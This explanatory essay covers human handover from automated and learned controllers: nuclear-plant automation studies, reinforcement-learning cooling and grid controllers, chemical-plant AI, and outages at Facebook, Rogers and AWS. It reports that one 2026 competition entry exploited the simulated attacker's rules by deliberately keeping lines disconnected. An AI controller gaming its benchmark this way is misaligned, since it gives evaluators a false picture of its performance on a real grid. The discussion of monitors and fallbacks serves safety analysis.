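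Each session began with a routine, roughly half-hour test of the pressure relief system. The test opened and closed 16 small pilot valves, which operate larger relief valves. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The automation could not go on to the next step, and the crew was supposed to close a separate block valve to stop the flow.

The researchers then introduced another disturbance, such as a leak or the loss of a cooling pump, which made the relief system operate again. Later the reactor shut down automatically, and the stuck valve caused trouble a third time. The researchers varied which valve failed and which disturbance followed, and randomly assigned these versions to the degrees of automation.

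With more automation, crews did not respond significantly more slowly or perform significantly worse, and their reported workload did not change significantly. Their situation awareness scores rose, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, had already described three related studies. The first took place in a French simulator in 2002. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no significant effect on situation awareness, on workload or on performance after a failure. The participants worked alone, and the reported statistics suggest there were only six of them. Jamieson and Skraaning describe them in one place as licensed operators and in another as mostly engineers.

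In a 2009 Halden experiment, the automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers looked for signs that crews were out of the loop, including poor performance and an expert observer's judgement. They examined 17 probable cases out of 144, but concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. This is reassuring about that system, but the experiment varied other things, such as staffing and displays, and did not compare high automation with low, so it could not show whether less automation would have been better.

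The remaining study suggests that the degree of automation is hard to measure in a real plant. Experts had sorted six simulated events by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the sorting by counting the automatic devices and timing how long each was active. They could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they question why design guidance still relies on a model whose predictions are doubtful.

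### The replies

Wickens and colleagues welcomed a test with professionals but did not accept that it contradicted the lumberjack effect. Their main objection was that a valve failed while the procedure system kept working. A more automated aid that keeps working might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. In their view, a proper test would have the aid stop, recommend a wrong step or leave out something important. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could test only one side of the trade-off.

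They also dispute the measure of situation awareness. At the end of each session, operators rated how important eight plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning chose this method partly to avoid interrupting the crews. But waiting until the end gave the operators time to work out what had happened, so a good score does not show that they understood the plant when the valve stuck.

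The operators' opinions fit the lumberjack effect better than their performance did. As automation increased, they reported more difficulty with being out of the loop and poorer cooperation with the system, and both trends were statistically significant. Jamieson and Skraaning give these ratings little weight because performance did not change and operators may dislike unfamiliar automation. Those are fair reasons for caution, but experienced operators may notice a problem before it is large enough to show up in eight crews' response times.

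Eight crews is a small sample but normal for this kind of research. An NRC study of crew sizes also used eight, from the Loviisa plant in Finland. A simple comparison of two degrees of automation across eight crews has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.15 times its standard deviation across crews. If that standard deviation were 60 seconds, the average slowdown from automation would have to be about 70 seconds. A 30-second delay could matter in a real emergency but would probably go undetected.

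In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding equivalent data from two more scenarios, and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They estimated that this larger analysis had a 94% chance (its statistical power) of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. This weakens the objection about sample size, though the analysis could still have missed a smaller effect.

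Later critics pointed out that the crews faced a stuck valve in every session, so it could hardly have surprised them after the first. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the crews did not simply learn the answer. Some found the block valve quickly, some took less productive approaches and some never solved the problem. The task stayed difficult, but crews could still have been expecting a fault, whereas people in the complacency experiments described earlier did badly because they had stopped looking for one.

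### What counts as a failure

Jamieson and Skraaning also criticise the kinds of failure used in laboratory studies. In many experiments the automation stops working, or makes mistakes at random, for no reason that the participants could discover. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argue that this definition of failure is too narrow, and use three aviation events to show why. Automation can cause serious trouble while every component works as its designers intended. A sensor may supply false readings, two automatic functions may conflict, or the system may enter a mode the crew does not know about. On Asiana 214, for example, the autothrottle had not broken down when it stopped controlling the speed.

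By this standard, a stuck valve that stops an automated procedure is a realistic automation failure. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, propose a different way to classify failures but agree that operators who lose the automation's help will regard it as having failed, whatever the technical cause.

This is a good criticism of the laboratory studies, but it does not fully answer Wickens and colleagues. When a procedure cannot continue, the crew has a strong hint that something is wrong, so the failure mainly tests whether they can solve the problem. If the procedure instead skips a step and marks it as complete, the crew has no such hint, and the failure also tests whether anyone notices. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and the Halden result may show that automation harms a crew's performance less when its failures are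 obvious.

### Which explanation fits

The type of failure and the small number of crews probably explain most of the disagreement about performance. Jamieson and Skraaning cite other studies of professionals or military personnel in their support, but these were also small, and some had results that pointed against their position. In one, six military personnel responded more slowly with more automation when it was unreliable, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.16). In Metzger and Parasuraman's simulation with 20 air traffic controllers, one comparison favoured working without the unreliable aid (p = 0.14). The 2014 meta-analysis counted both differences as zero. These results are poor evidence against the effect among professionals, though they are too weak to prove it exists.

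A small sample cannot explain why situation awareness rose. The awareness scores drew on more data because the operators answered individually, but the three people in a crew experienced the same events, so their answers are not independent. Jamieson and Skraaning found a steady rise across the four degrees of automation (p = 0.01), while their 2018 presentation reported a borderline result for the overall difference (p = 0.05). Automation may have freed the operators to think about the plant, but given how Jamieson and Skraaning measured awareness, the result is too uncertain to overturn the laboratory findings.

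Training could also have protected the crews, because licensed operators know how a relief system should behave, while students using an unfamiliar program have no comparable knowledge. But training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since experienced pilots and air traffic controllers also have trouble when automation fails. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that experts were less affected than students, although it included only three studies of experts.

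Teamwork may also protect crews, because one operator can watch the plant while another follows the procedure. The French participants worked alone and also showed no significant effect after a failure, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because there were only about six of them. A crew is not always a safeguard, though. At Marshall, a whole team of pipeline staff talked themselves out of a correct suspicion.

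Realism probably made a difference by changing the task. The Halden crews were working through a procedure, with plant displays around them and other problems developing at the same time. Even with high automation, they had to understand what each step was for. Someone who watches a program make one kind of decision on a laboratory computer has less to think about. If this is right, designers should consider what thinking the automation leaves for the crew rather than rely on the number of automated steps.

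To tell these explanations apart, researchers could give the same crews both an obvious failure and a hidden one, and have some operators work alone. They would need many more people, about 34 crews of three (102 operators), to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference half as large as its standard deviation across crews. Few research programmes could recruit that many from working plants, but several could use the same scenarios and combine their results.

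Neither side has tested the gradual loss of skill that worried Bainbridge. The Halden operators used each degree of automation for only one session, and they had learned their jobs on plants where they did much of the work themselves. Their results provide some evidence about whether a crew keeps track of the plant during a shift, but almost none about a crew that has used the automation for ten years.

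### AI aids in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are now adding AI to computer-based procedures, mostly in small trials with students. *AutoGraph* (2025) describes a system that models how operators use their displays and automates the execution of procedures. Six graduate students in nuclear science took part in a simulator study under time pressure. They circled each action on a card before performing it and marked it again afterwards, a common precaution in nuclear plants, and none left out a step. This result is encouraging for the use of the card, but even if the students had completed 300 steps without an omission, the true omission rate could plausibly be as high as one in 100.

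*NuHF Claw* (2026) describes an AI agent that monitors operators, assesses how they are coping and supports them as they follow procedures. The developers tried it with three graduate students on a full-scope simulator of a gas-cooled reactor, using shutdown tests that included automatic power reduction and manual temperature control. A trial this small can show that the software runs in a realistic setting, but not whether a licensed crew would notice the agent's mistakes.

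The largest of these recent studies was done outside the nuclear industry. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) divided 92 people into four groups of 23 in a simulated formaldehyde plant and gave one group an AI decision support system. Groups of that size allow much better comparisons than smaller ones. The participants had training in chemical engineering, but their average age was 25 and only some knew about control room work, so they are closer to trainees than to experienced operators.

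The NRC has been investigating how far results from beginners apply to professionals. After three initial experiments at its human performance test facility, it planned to check the findings with formerly licensed operators, using a full-scale analogue simulator and a smaller digital one. If beginners and former operators respond similarly to automation, researchers could run large studies cheaply on beginners and save licensed crews for questions that need them.

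Other recent work examines how much of a procedure to automate. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation*, examined workload and trust at different levels of automation during a simulated emergency. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) broke operators' diagnosis and action into smaller mental steps and used these steps to define levels of automation. These levels could help designers automate a tedious search for readings and leave the diagnosis to the crew. But a low workload before a failure does not mean the crew could take over afterwards. To test this for an AI assistant, researchers would need to let licensed crews use it until they were comfortable, and then have it recommend a plausible but wrong step.

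## Handover from a learned controller to a human

When a stuck valve halted the automated procedure at Halden, the crews could see that they had to act. A learned controller may not give operators such a sign. It can keep issuing commands in conditions it handles badly, and nobody has written down where those conditions begin.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

An engineer who designs a conventional controller chooses its operating limits. A voltage regulator, for example, might work between 90% and 110% of normal voltage and switch itself off outside that range. Even if the limits are badly chosen, an operator can look them up in the manual and compare them with the readings on the screen.

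The range of conditions a learned controller can handle depends on what its training data happened to contain, and engineers can find that range only by testing. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a program called BCOOLER that runs the water-chilling plant of a large building using 50 readings. Even if each reading could only be high or low, there would be about a quadrillion combinations, while a month of operation supplies about 10,000 examples. Most of those combinations never occur, but those that arise in a rare emergency are unlikely to be among the examples.

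A learned controller can score well on recorded data despite gaps in what it has learned. BCOOLER's first data came from a controller with fixed rules, which left many settings unchanged. Luo and colleagues found that the neural networks they trained on this data often made predictions from the other readings alone. Those predictions were accurate on the old data but useless for choosing new settings. The team caught the problem by asking cooling engineers what should happen in particular situations and turning a few dozen of their expectations into tests. For example, running too many chillers when demand is low should waste energy.

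BCOOLER's behaviour also came to depend on a faulty thermometer. At times the thermometer inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which delivered water at 45°F. If a technician had then corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would have delivered water at 47°F until BCOOLER learned to lower it. Luo and colleagues show the jump in readings when somebody recalibrated the chiller thermometers, but they do not report that the water exceeded the limit as a result. An operator would not have found BCOOLER's reliance on the faulty thermometer in any manual.

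### What is new since 1983

Mica Endsley, who studied takeovers from expert systems with Kiris in the 1990s, updated Bainbridge's argument for AI. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, lists five ironies:

- AI is still not very intelligent, so people have to make up for its limits.
- The more intelligent and adaptive it is, the less people understand it.
- The more capable it is, the worse people become at compensating for its shortcomings.
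- The more intelligent it is, the more obscure it is, so people are less able to judge its limits and biases or when to use it.
- The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is for people to tell how far to trust it.

Bainbridge described people who lose the ability to make up for a machine's failures. She did not consider a controller whose limits even its developers don't know, or one that changes after operators have learned how it behaves. For example, engineers retrained BCOOLER every day.

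Natural-language reports from AI assistants are also new, and they can hide signs of trouble that an operator would see on the gauges, such as a reading that flickers or differs from the one next to it. An assistant can combine old, new and conflicting readings in one fluent sentence and present them all with equal certainty.

Endsley's claim that AI is not very intelligent is now her most outdated. She wrote that ChatGPT could only rephrase the information in its database and predict the next words, which poorly describes current models. Her narrower point, that an AI system has to recognise when it cannot handle a situation, still matters in a control room.

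People also have trouble judging their own awareness of a situation. Those who realise they have lost track of events usually act cautiously and look for more information. But Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found a very poor correlation between people's awareness of a situation and their own ratings of that awareness. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% believed the car's automation improved their awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent. An operator may therefore accept control without asking for the time they need to catch up.

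### The time a handover needs

Suppose a learned controller manages part of a grid, and a heatwave pushes demand beyond anything in its training data. Its actions work at first but gradually become less effective, until the controller, a separate monitor or the operator detects the problem, or a relay disconnects something. Control then passes to the operator. Before choosing and carrying out a remedy, the operator has to find out which equipment is out of service, what the controller has changed recently and which of those changes are still taking effect.

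The handover can succeed only if:

time available > detection time + orientation time + decision time + action time

The time available runs from the first sign of trouble until it is too late to prevent the damage. Orientation means rebuilding the operator's current picture of the system, which Bainbridge called working storage.

Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) give figures for a slow problem in *Learning to run a power network with trust*. In their simulated grid, an overloaded line disconnects after about 15 minutes, and they judged that an operator should ideally have 35 minutes' warning of a failure. The other times in this table are invented.

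| Case | Available | Detection | Orientation | Decision | Action | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast voltage problem | 30 s | 5 s | 20 s | 10 s | 10 s | 45 s |
| Overload, operator following events | 15 min | 2 min | 3 min | 4 min | 2 min | 11 min |
| Overload, operator out of the loop | 15 min | 2 min | 15 min | 4 min | 2 min | 23 min |
| Same operator, warned early | 35 min | 2 min | 15 min | 4 min | 2 min | 23 min |

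The 15 minutes of orientation is the low end of the time Bainbridge says manual operators spent getting a feel for the plant before a shift. An operator who needs that long loses the line with eight minutes of work still to do. Detecting the overload instantly would save only two of those minutes. Keeping the operator informed beforehand, or showing the controller's recent actions on one screen, could save many more.

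In the fast case, no realistic improvement would let the operator respond in time. Even with instant detection, the operator needs 40 seconds to respond and has only 30. Voltage can get out of control this quickly, as it did in the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, so an automatic device has to act first and the operator's work begins afterwards. If a company names a human as the backup for such a controller, the controller has no backup during those 30 seconds.

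Designers should also plan for a slow handover instead of an average one. If 11 minutes is the average for an attentive operator, some handovers will take longer than 15. Endsley asks for handovers that give people time to rebuild their awareness, which in practice means warning them before the controller reaches its limit.

### Warning signs and fallbacks

One way to give that warning is to have the controller estimate its own confidence. BCOOLER uses ten neural networks with the same design but different random starting weights. If they make similar predictions, the program treats the prediction as reliable. It rejects a setting unless:

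average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ limit

If the limit is 45°F and the networks predict 44.2°F on average with a standard deviation of 0.5°F, the average plus the standard deviation is 44.7°F and the setting passes, but a standard deviation of 1.2°F would raise the sum to 45.4°F and the setting would fail.

This method fails when all ten networks are wrong in the same way. They are trained on the same data, so if that data leads all of them to ignore a setting, their predictions may agree closely about a change whose effect none of them has learned. The margin is also modest, because if the real errors followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, a setting that only just passed would still break the limit about 16% of the time.

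A separate monitor can instead compare current readings with the training data and warn when they look unfamiliar. The simplest version checks how far each reading is from its usual value. It will miss a new combination of ordinary readings, such as high wind output, low demand and one line out for repair. It will also flag harmless changes, such as more accurate readings from a recalibrated thermometer. If engineers retrain the monitor every day, it will miss slow wear, because each day's slightly worse readings become part of what it treats as normal.

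The third method is a fallback, a simple controller that engineers have verified and that takes over when the learned one breaks a limit or finds no acceptable action. It is the strongest of these methods because nobody has to know the learned controller's envelope in advance. But it helps only if something triggers it, and a bad action can stay within every limit that engineers thought to set. The fallback may also take over in a state that it would never have produced and that nobody tested it in. And some systems have no safe, simple action to fall back on. A building can usually tolerate an hour of inefficient cooling, but an overloaded power line will disconnect if nobody acts.

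### Learning to run a power network with trust

In 2021 Marot and colleagues ran a competition with about 100 participants to see whether AI programs, called agents, could warn a human before failing. The agents ran a simulated power grid, a third of a standard 118-junction test network, through 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps. An agent could switch lines, change the output of power stations or reconfigure substations, but only one substation per step. About once a day, an automated opponent disconnected one of ten lines for between two and eight hours. A run ended in a blackout if any customers lost power.

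An agent could also raise an alarm and name one of three areas of the grid. Each alarm used one unit of the imaginary operator's attention budget. The budget held at most three units and recovered at 1.5 units a day, so an agent that had used it up had to wait 16 hours before it could raise another alarm.

If the agent avoided a blackout, its alarm score for the week was 100. If it had a blackout without a valid warning, the score was −200. Warnings 10 minutes ahead or less were too late to help an operator, and those more than an hour ahead were too vague. For a valid warning:

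alarm score = 100 × [1 − ((35 − minutes of warning) ÷ 25)²] × area factor

The area factor was 1 for the right area and 0.67 for the wrong area. Marot and colleagues print the formula without the square, but the scores they list match only if it is included. An agent that named the right area and raised the alarm just as a line became overloaded, 15 minutes before the blackout, would earn 36 points. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

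The two best agents each got through 16 of the 24 weeks without a blackout. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of its eight. For the winner's other three blackouts, the best warning came exactly 10 minutes ahead. Late warnings often followed the sudden loss of a major line, when an operator would most want help.

The valid warnings were less useful than these totals suggest. Judging by the listed scores, only one of the nine named the right area, when guessing would have got about three right. Nine is a small sample, but an operator sent to the wrong part of the grid would lose much of the time the warning gained. Marot and colleagues also think some of the good timing was luck, because the agents had no budget left for another alarm and would probably have sent one if they could. The winner raised about 0.63 alarms a day, or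 roughly 80 over the whole test. The great majority were not followed by a blackout within the hour, although some may have marked real dangers that the agent then escaped.

A follow-up experiment suggests that it is harder to give warning before a capable controller fails. The researchers attached a simple alarm rule to two agents, one that did nothing and one that searched for good remedies. Both agents failed in all 24 month-long scenarios. The rule gave a valid warning before 14 of the passive agent's failures but only 10 of the active agent's. After the researchers added a check on what would happen if another line failed, the figures rose to 21 and 13. A grid with a passive controller fails soon after an overload appears, which is also why doing nothing is a poor fallback. An active controller solves many overloads and fails for more complicated reasons.

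No human took part in the competition. It represented the operator as a number that rose and fell, and each run ended at the blackout, so the results cannot show whether a person who received a valid warning would have prevented it.

### AI4REALNET

AI4REALNET, a European research project running from October 2023 to March 2027, is meant to bring people into such tests. It covers power grids, railways and air traffic, and its members include the grid companies RTE and TenneT. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on CORDIS, the European Union's research site, describes three arrangements: full human control, people and AI learning from each other, and full AI control. The researchers have defined 12 test scenarios and 62 performance measures, and written programs that imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures.

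The project includes a program that predicts when an AI agent is about to fail. Another part estimates uncertainty with methods such as conformal prediction, which uses the errors on past cases to set a margin that should cover a chosen share of future ones, such as 90%. The margin is reliable only while future cases resemble past ones, so it is least reliable in the severe storms and multiple failures that NERC worries about.

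The progress report, which covers the period to September 2025, sets out how to measure operators' workload and trust but gives no results from operators. In *AINETUS*, a February 2026 presentation on the project's software, project coordinator Bessa (2026) said the team planned to bring the components together on a computer at RTE that April. One tool, GridOptions, has gone further. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes it as an advisory system in a grid control room, where the human operator carries out every action. Studying its use can show whether operators find the advice useful, but not whether they could take over from a closed-loop controller.

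The project's 2026 competition dropped the alarms from the score. Running costs counted for 80% and the use of renewable energy for 20%. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes one leading entry, which completed 189 of 208 scenarios without any learned decision rule. It combined simplified power-flow calculations with short simulations of the best candidate actions. This is good evidence that a grid controller can perform well without a learned envelope.

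The competition result is weaker evidence about performance on a real grid, because the entry also took advantage of the competition's rules. The simulated attacker would not strike a region if one of its target lines was already out of service, so the controller deliberately kept some lines disconnected. Doing that on a real grid would not protect it from a storm and would leave fewer lines to carry the power. The controller's simulations also looked only ten minutes ahead, so on their own they could not give an operator the 35 minutes' warning that Marot and colleagues wanted.

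### Google's cooling systems

Learned controllers have run real equipment for years, mostly where conditions change slowly. In 2016, Google gave its data centre operators a program that recommended cooling settings. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some better practices from the program but found its advice took too much effort to carry out, and asked whether they could get the savings without the manual work. They wanted to give up a manual task that had become tedious, unlike the night-shift operators in Bainbridge's anecdote.

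By 2018 the program controlled the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors and discarded low-confidence actions. It sent the chosen settings to a local system at the data centre, which checked them against its own limits. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and conventional rules would take over smoothly. Gamble and Gao report average energy savings of about 30%, even though engineers had restricted the program to a narrow range of conditions for safety.

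The BCOOLER trials, run with the building-management company Trane, used a similar method at two sites outside Google. One was a university campus and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. BCOOLER and the conventional controller alternated, usually daily, for three months at each site. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept conditions within the set limits about as often as the conventional controller.

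BCOOLER had to stay within 59 limits on its settings and 24 on the readings those settings would produce. Building managers had never had to state their requirements so exactly, and some of the limits contradicted one another. Control returned to the conventional system when these contradictions left BCOOLER with no allowed action, or when it broke a limit by more than a set amount. An operator had to flip a switch before BCOOLER could take control, and staff could switch it off.

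These safeguards transferred control of the plant to another machine, so nobody had to run the chillers by hand at short notice. Operators still had to decide whether to return control to the AI. That decision could be difficult because they would have had trouble telling BCOOLER's mistakes from its experiments. About 5% of the time, it tried a promising setting with uncertain effects to collect data on the result.

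It is unclear how widely such systems run today. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the BCOOLER work as two field experiments, not a lasting deployment, and does not treat Google's data centres as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning without a public first-hand source on the type of controller. Gamble and Gao's account is eight years old, so it is weak evidence of how Google runs its cooling now.

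The savings are disputed too. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes criticism that Google's original figure of 40% had not been peer reviewed and could not be reproduced, but cites savings of 14% to 21% from a learned controller in another working data centre. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are not always comparable.

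### The ENEOS Materials plant

A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, is a clearer example of a learned controller in long service. ENEOS Materials uses the plant to make butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, and purifies it in a distillation column. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level in the column steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The plant's conventional controllers had not done this well enough to replace the operators.

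ENEOS and the automation company Yokogawa trained a reinforcement learning program on a simulator built from plant data. For six months operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the settings they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The program then ran the valves by itself for 35 days in January and February 2022. Operators never took over manually, and all the product met specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS formally adopted the program in March 2023, after almost a year of further testing. By 2026 it had been in service for more than four years, and the company credits it with cutting steam use by about 40% compared with manual control.

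Engineers limited what the AI could do, and the plant's existing alarms and automatic shutdowns stayed active. Operators could stop the AI at any time. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could switch it off, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators now feel comfortable with it, and one employee put its reliability at "100%".

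Yokogawa sells the system and sponsored Control Global's report, so both accounts have a reason to favour it. Four years in service is still good evidence that a learned controller can run one well-chosen part of a plant. It is much weaker evidence about handover, because Control Global reports no problems with the program that would have tested a handover. The early phone calls suggest that operators were checking the controller's actions closely. Their later comfort may be justified, or it may be complacency.

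The plant's fallback is also less automatic than BCOOLER's. Staff say they can stop the AI and return to normal operation if something goes wrong, but normal operation meant that an operator adjusted those two valves by hand. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, the operators together got practice about 35,000 times a year, and the AI now makes nearly all of those adjustments. The 15-minute interval suggests that an operator who had to take over would have some time to think, but anyone who joined after the spring of 2022 may never have run the column by hand for a full shift.

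## Automated network and site-reliability operations

Few operators have given up as much manual work as those who run large computer services. At Google, thousands of machines start up, fail or go for repair every day without staff effort. Google engineers coined the job title "site reliability engineer" in 2003, according to TechTarget's *Google SREs test the limits of infrastructure automation*. Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping such services running, largely by writing software to do it. Engineers still take turns on call for whatever the software can't fix.

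### From typed commands to self-repair

*The Evolution of Automation at Google*, a chapter of Google's book on SRE, describes the move from manual to automated operations in five steps. Its example is failover, which means switching a database from one location to another, usually after a fault. At first, an engineer types the commands. Next, the engineer saves them in a script for that database. Then a shared script handles many services. Later, the database comes with its own failover script, and finally it detects the fault and switches over without anyone's help.

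Google's advertising database needed the last step because of Borg, a system that assigns programs to machines and moves them around, often once or twice a week. Each manual failover took 30 to 90 minutes. With an average of 1.5 moves a week at an hour each:

downtime = (1.5 × 60 minutes) ÷ (7 × 24 × 60 minutes) ≈ 0.9%

Google estimated that its database would be available 99% of the time at best, which was not enough. Each failover had to take less than 30 seconds, and no procedure that involved a person could be that fast. In 2009 a Google team finished a program called Decider, which completed failovers within that limit 95% of the time. Routine work on the database fell by 95%, and the failure of a single database task no longer woke anyone up.

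Google also stopped configuring machines one at a time. Engineers once logged in to a machine and typed changes. As the number of machines grew, they wrote programs that checked settings across a whole cluster (a large group of machines) and corrected any that were wrong. For security, Google later replaced direct logins with programs that carry out only permitted actions and record each one. Software now automatically corrects small deviations in a machine's settings and deals with broken machines. Engineers still troubleshoot other faults, and Google says that to do this well, they need to be able to see how the system works inside.

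The same software can spread a mistake quickly. Google engineers set up one storage cluster to leave the first disk in each machine unused. A year later, an automatic program treated an unused first disk as a sign that the machine was empty and safe to erase. It wiped the entire cluster, which held several petabytes (millions of gigabytes). Google had other live copies of the data.

### The cost Google acknowledges

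Google cites Bainbridge and accepts her argument that operators lose skills they don't practice, but adds that the manual actions themselves may disappear. Bainbridge's operators could still turn a valve by hand, even if they might have forgotten how far to turn it, whereas an engineer who remembers exactly how to move a database by hand could find that the command no longer exists.

Automation can also remove a way to learn the job. Google's cluster team once hired someone new every few months, about as often as it opened a new cluster, and new hires learned how a service worked internally by setting it up in the new cluster. Then managers asked for five clusters in one week, and software took over much of the setup.

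Disuse affects the software too. A failover program that runs only every few months is fragile, because the systems around it have changed since it last ran. Google also found that setup programs got worse after it handed them to a separate team that did not know the services well enough to notice missing steps.

Google still strongly favours automation and says many of its services could not survive without it. The failover figures support that view, but they do not show whether engineers can cope when the automation itself fails. Three large outages give some evidence on that.

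### Facebook, 4 October 2021

Facebook (2021), now called Meta, traced its outage to routine maintenance on its backbone, the network of cables that links its data centres. Staff issued a command to check how much capacity was available, and the command disconnected the whole backbone. An auditing program should have blocked the command, but a bug prevented it from doing so.

A second automatic system then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites answer queries to the domain name system (DNS), which converts a web address into the numerical address of a server. A site that can't reach the data centres stops advertising itself to the internet, because this can mean its own connection is faulty. That works well when one site has a problem, but this time every site lost contact at once and withdrew, so nobody could find Facebook's servers, although the DNS servers were still running.

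Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres remotely because both the usual and backup connections were down. The loss of DNS also broke many of the tools they used to investigate outages. The company had to send people to the buildings, where strict security slowed them down and the routers were hard to modify even with physical access.

Once the backbone was working, engineers had to bring services back gradually. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden rise could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. The network-monitoring company ThousandEyes puts the outage at more than seven hours. Facebook's engineers knew how to repair the network but could not reach it, and nothing in the company's account suggests that they had lost their skills.

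### Rogers, 8 July 2022

Rogers, a Canadian telecom company, lost its mobile, home phone and internet services across the country for about 26 hours, affecting more than 12 million customers. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) reports that staff were in the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade when, at 4:43 a.m., they deleted a filter that limited how much routing information some routers passed on. The information flooded the network's core routers, which had no overload limit and crashed.

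Rogers first rated the upgrade as high risk, but its risk-assessment program lowered the rating after each successful phase. By the sixth phase the rating was low, so staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory or get senior approval. Lowering the rating this way repeats the error of an operator who becomes complacent after a run of successes. Five successes would be weak evidence even if the phases had been alike, because a process with a 10% chance of failing in each phase gets through five phases 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The phases were not alike, and deleting this kind of filter is dangerous regardless of earlier successes.

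The network that engineers used to manage the routers ran through the same core, so they lost access to it. Most staff also had Rogers phones, so about five hours into the outage, the company was sending SIM cards from competing networks to its sites to let people talk to each other. Without the routers' error logs, engineers needed about 14 hours to find the cause. They had made several changes that night and at first suspected the wrong one.

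Emergency calls failed for a related reason. Many phones will use another company's network for an emergency call if they lose their own. Rogers' radio masts were still transmitting, so many phones stayed connected to a network that could not complete the call.

Engineers then restored service region by region and limited how fast phones could reconnect, a precaution Rogers had learned from an outage in 2021. Rogers has since built a separate management network and given its response teams backup phones. Canada's telecom regulator, the CRTC, reports in its *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) that Rogers confirmed it had carried out all the recommended measures.

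### Amazon, 19–20 October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Snapchat and Atlassian among the services that an AWS failure in northern Virginia disrupted. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the failure began when two copies of the same automatic program interfered with each other.

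DynamoDB, an AWS database, depends on hundreds of thousands of DNS records. A program called the planner regularly writes a new plan that lists which servers each address should lead to. Three copies of another program, the enactor, put these plans into effect independently, so that one can fail without stopping the work. The conflict had four steps:

1. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, began applying it and was unusually delayed.
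2. Meanwhile the planner wrote many newer plans, and a second enactor applied the newest.
3. The delayed enactor, still relying on its first check, replaced the newest plan with its old one at DynamoDB's main address.
4. The second enactor cleaned up outdated plans and deleted the old one, which was now in use.

DynamoDB's main address now led to no servers. The deletion also left the records in a state that no enactor could update, so people had to repair them by hand.

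The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers had identified the DNS records as the source by 12:38 a.m. By 1:15 they had repaired some internal tools they needed for the recovery, and by 2:25 they had restored the records.

But another system, which keeps track of AWS's physical servers, had lost contact with many of them during the failure. It tried to re-register them all at once, and the registrations took so long that they expired before they finished. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies, then limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, which had registered every server by 5:28. Later, automatic health checks began removing healthy equipment from service, and engineers switched off the automatic removals at 9:36. The disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., after about 14 and a half hours. AWS also turned off the planner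 and the enactors worldwide until it could fix the flaw.

Switching off automation helped end this outage, but doing so is safe only if someone knows what the automation was doing and how the service will behave without it.

### AI agents that handle incidents

AI agents now do some of the investigation and repair. An agent reads alerts, searches logs and metrics, and suggests a likely cause. It may then restart the service, roll it back to an earlier version, or rewrite the faulty code. Amazon and Microsoft sell such agents.

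Agents do fairly well on one problem at a time. On *SREGym* (2026), which gives an agent a single incident in a live system, the best results were 72.6% for diagnosis and 78.5% for mitigation, meaning that the agent relieved the problem. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, built a harder test. They introduced about 60 faults in an hour into each of three online applications, with around six active at once. Every two minutes the agent had up to 110 seconds to work. It had to group the alerts that belonged to a fault, locate the cause and repair it before the fault ended by itself, which took 4 to 12 minutes. An agent earned a third of the credit for each stage, in that order:

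score = 100 × average over all faults of (stages completed in order ÷ 3)

An agent that grouped every alert correctly but did nothing else would score 33.

| System and model | Score | Faults grouped | Faults located | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 41.3 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% |
| Fixed rules, no AI model | 33.5 | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% |
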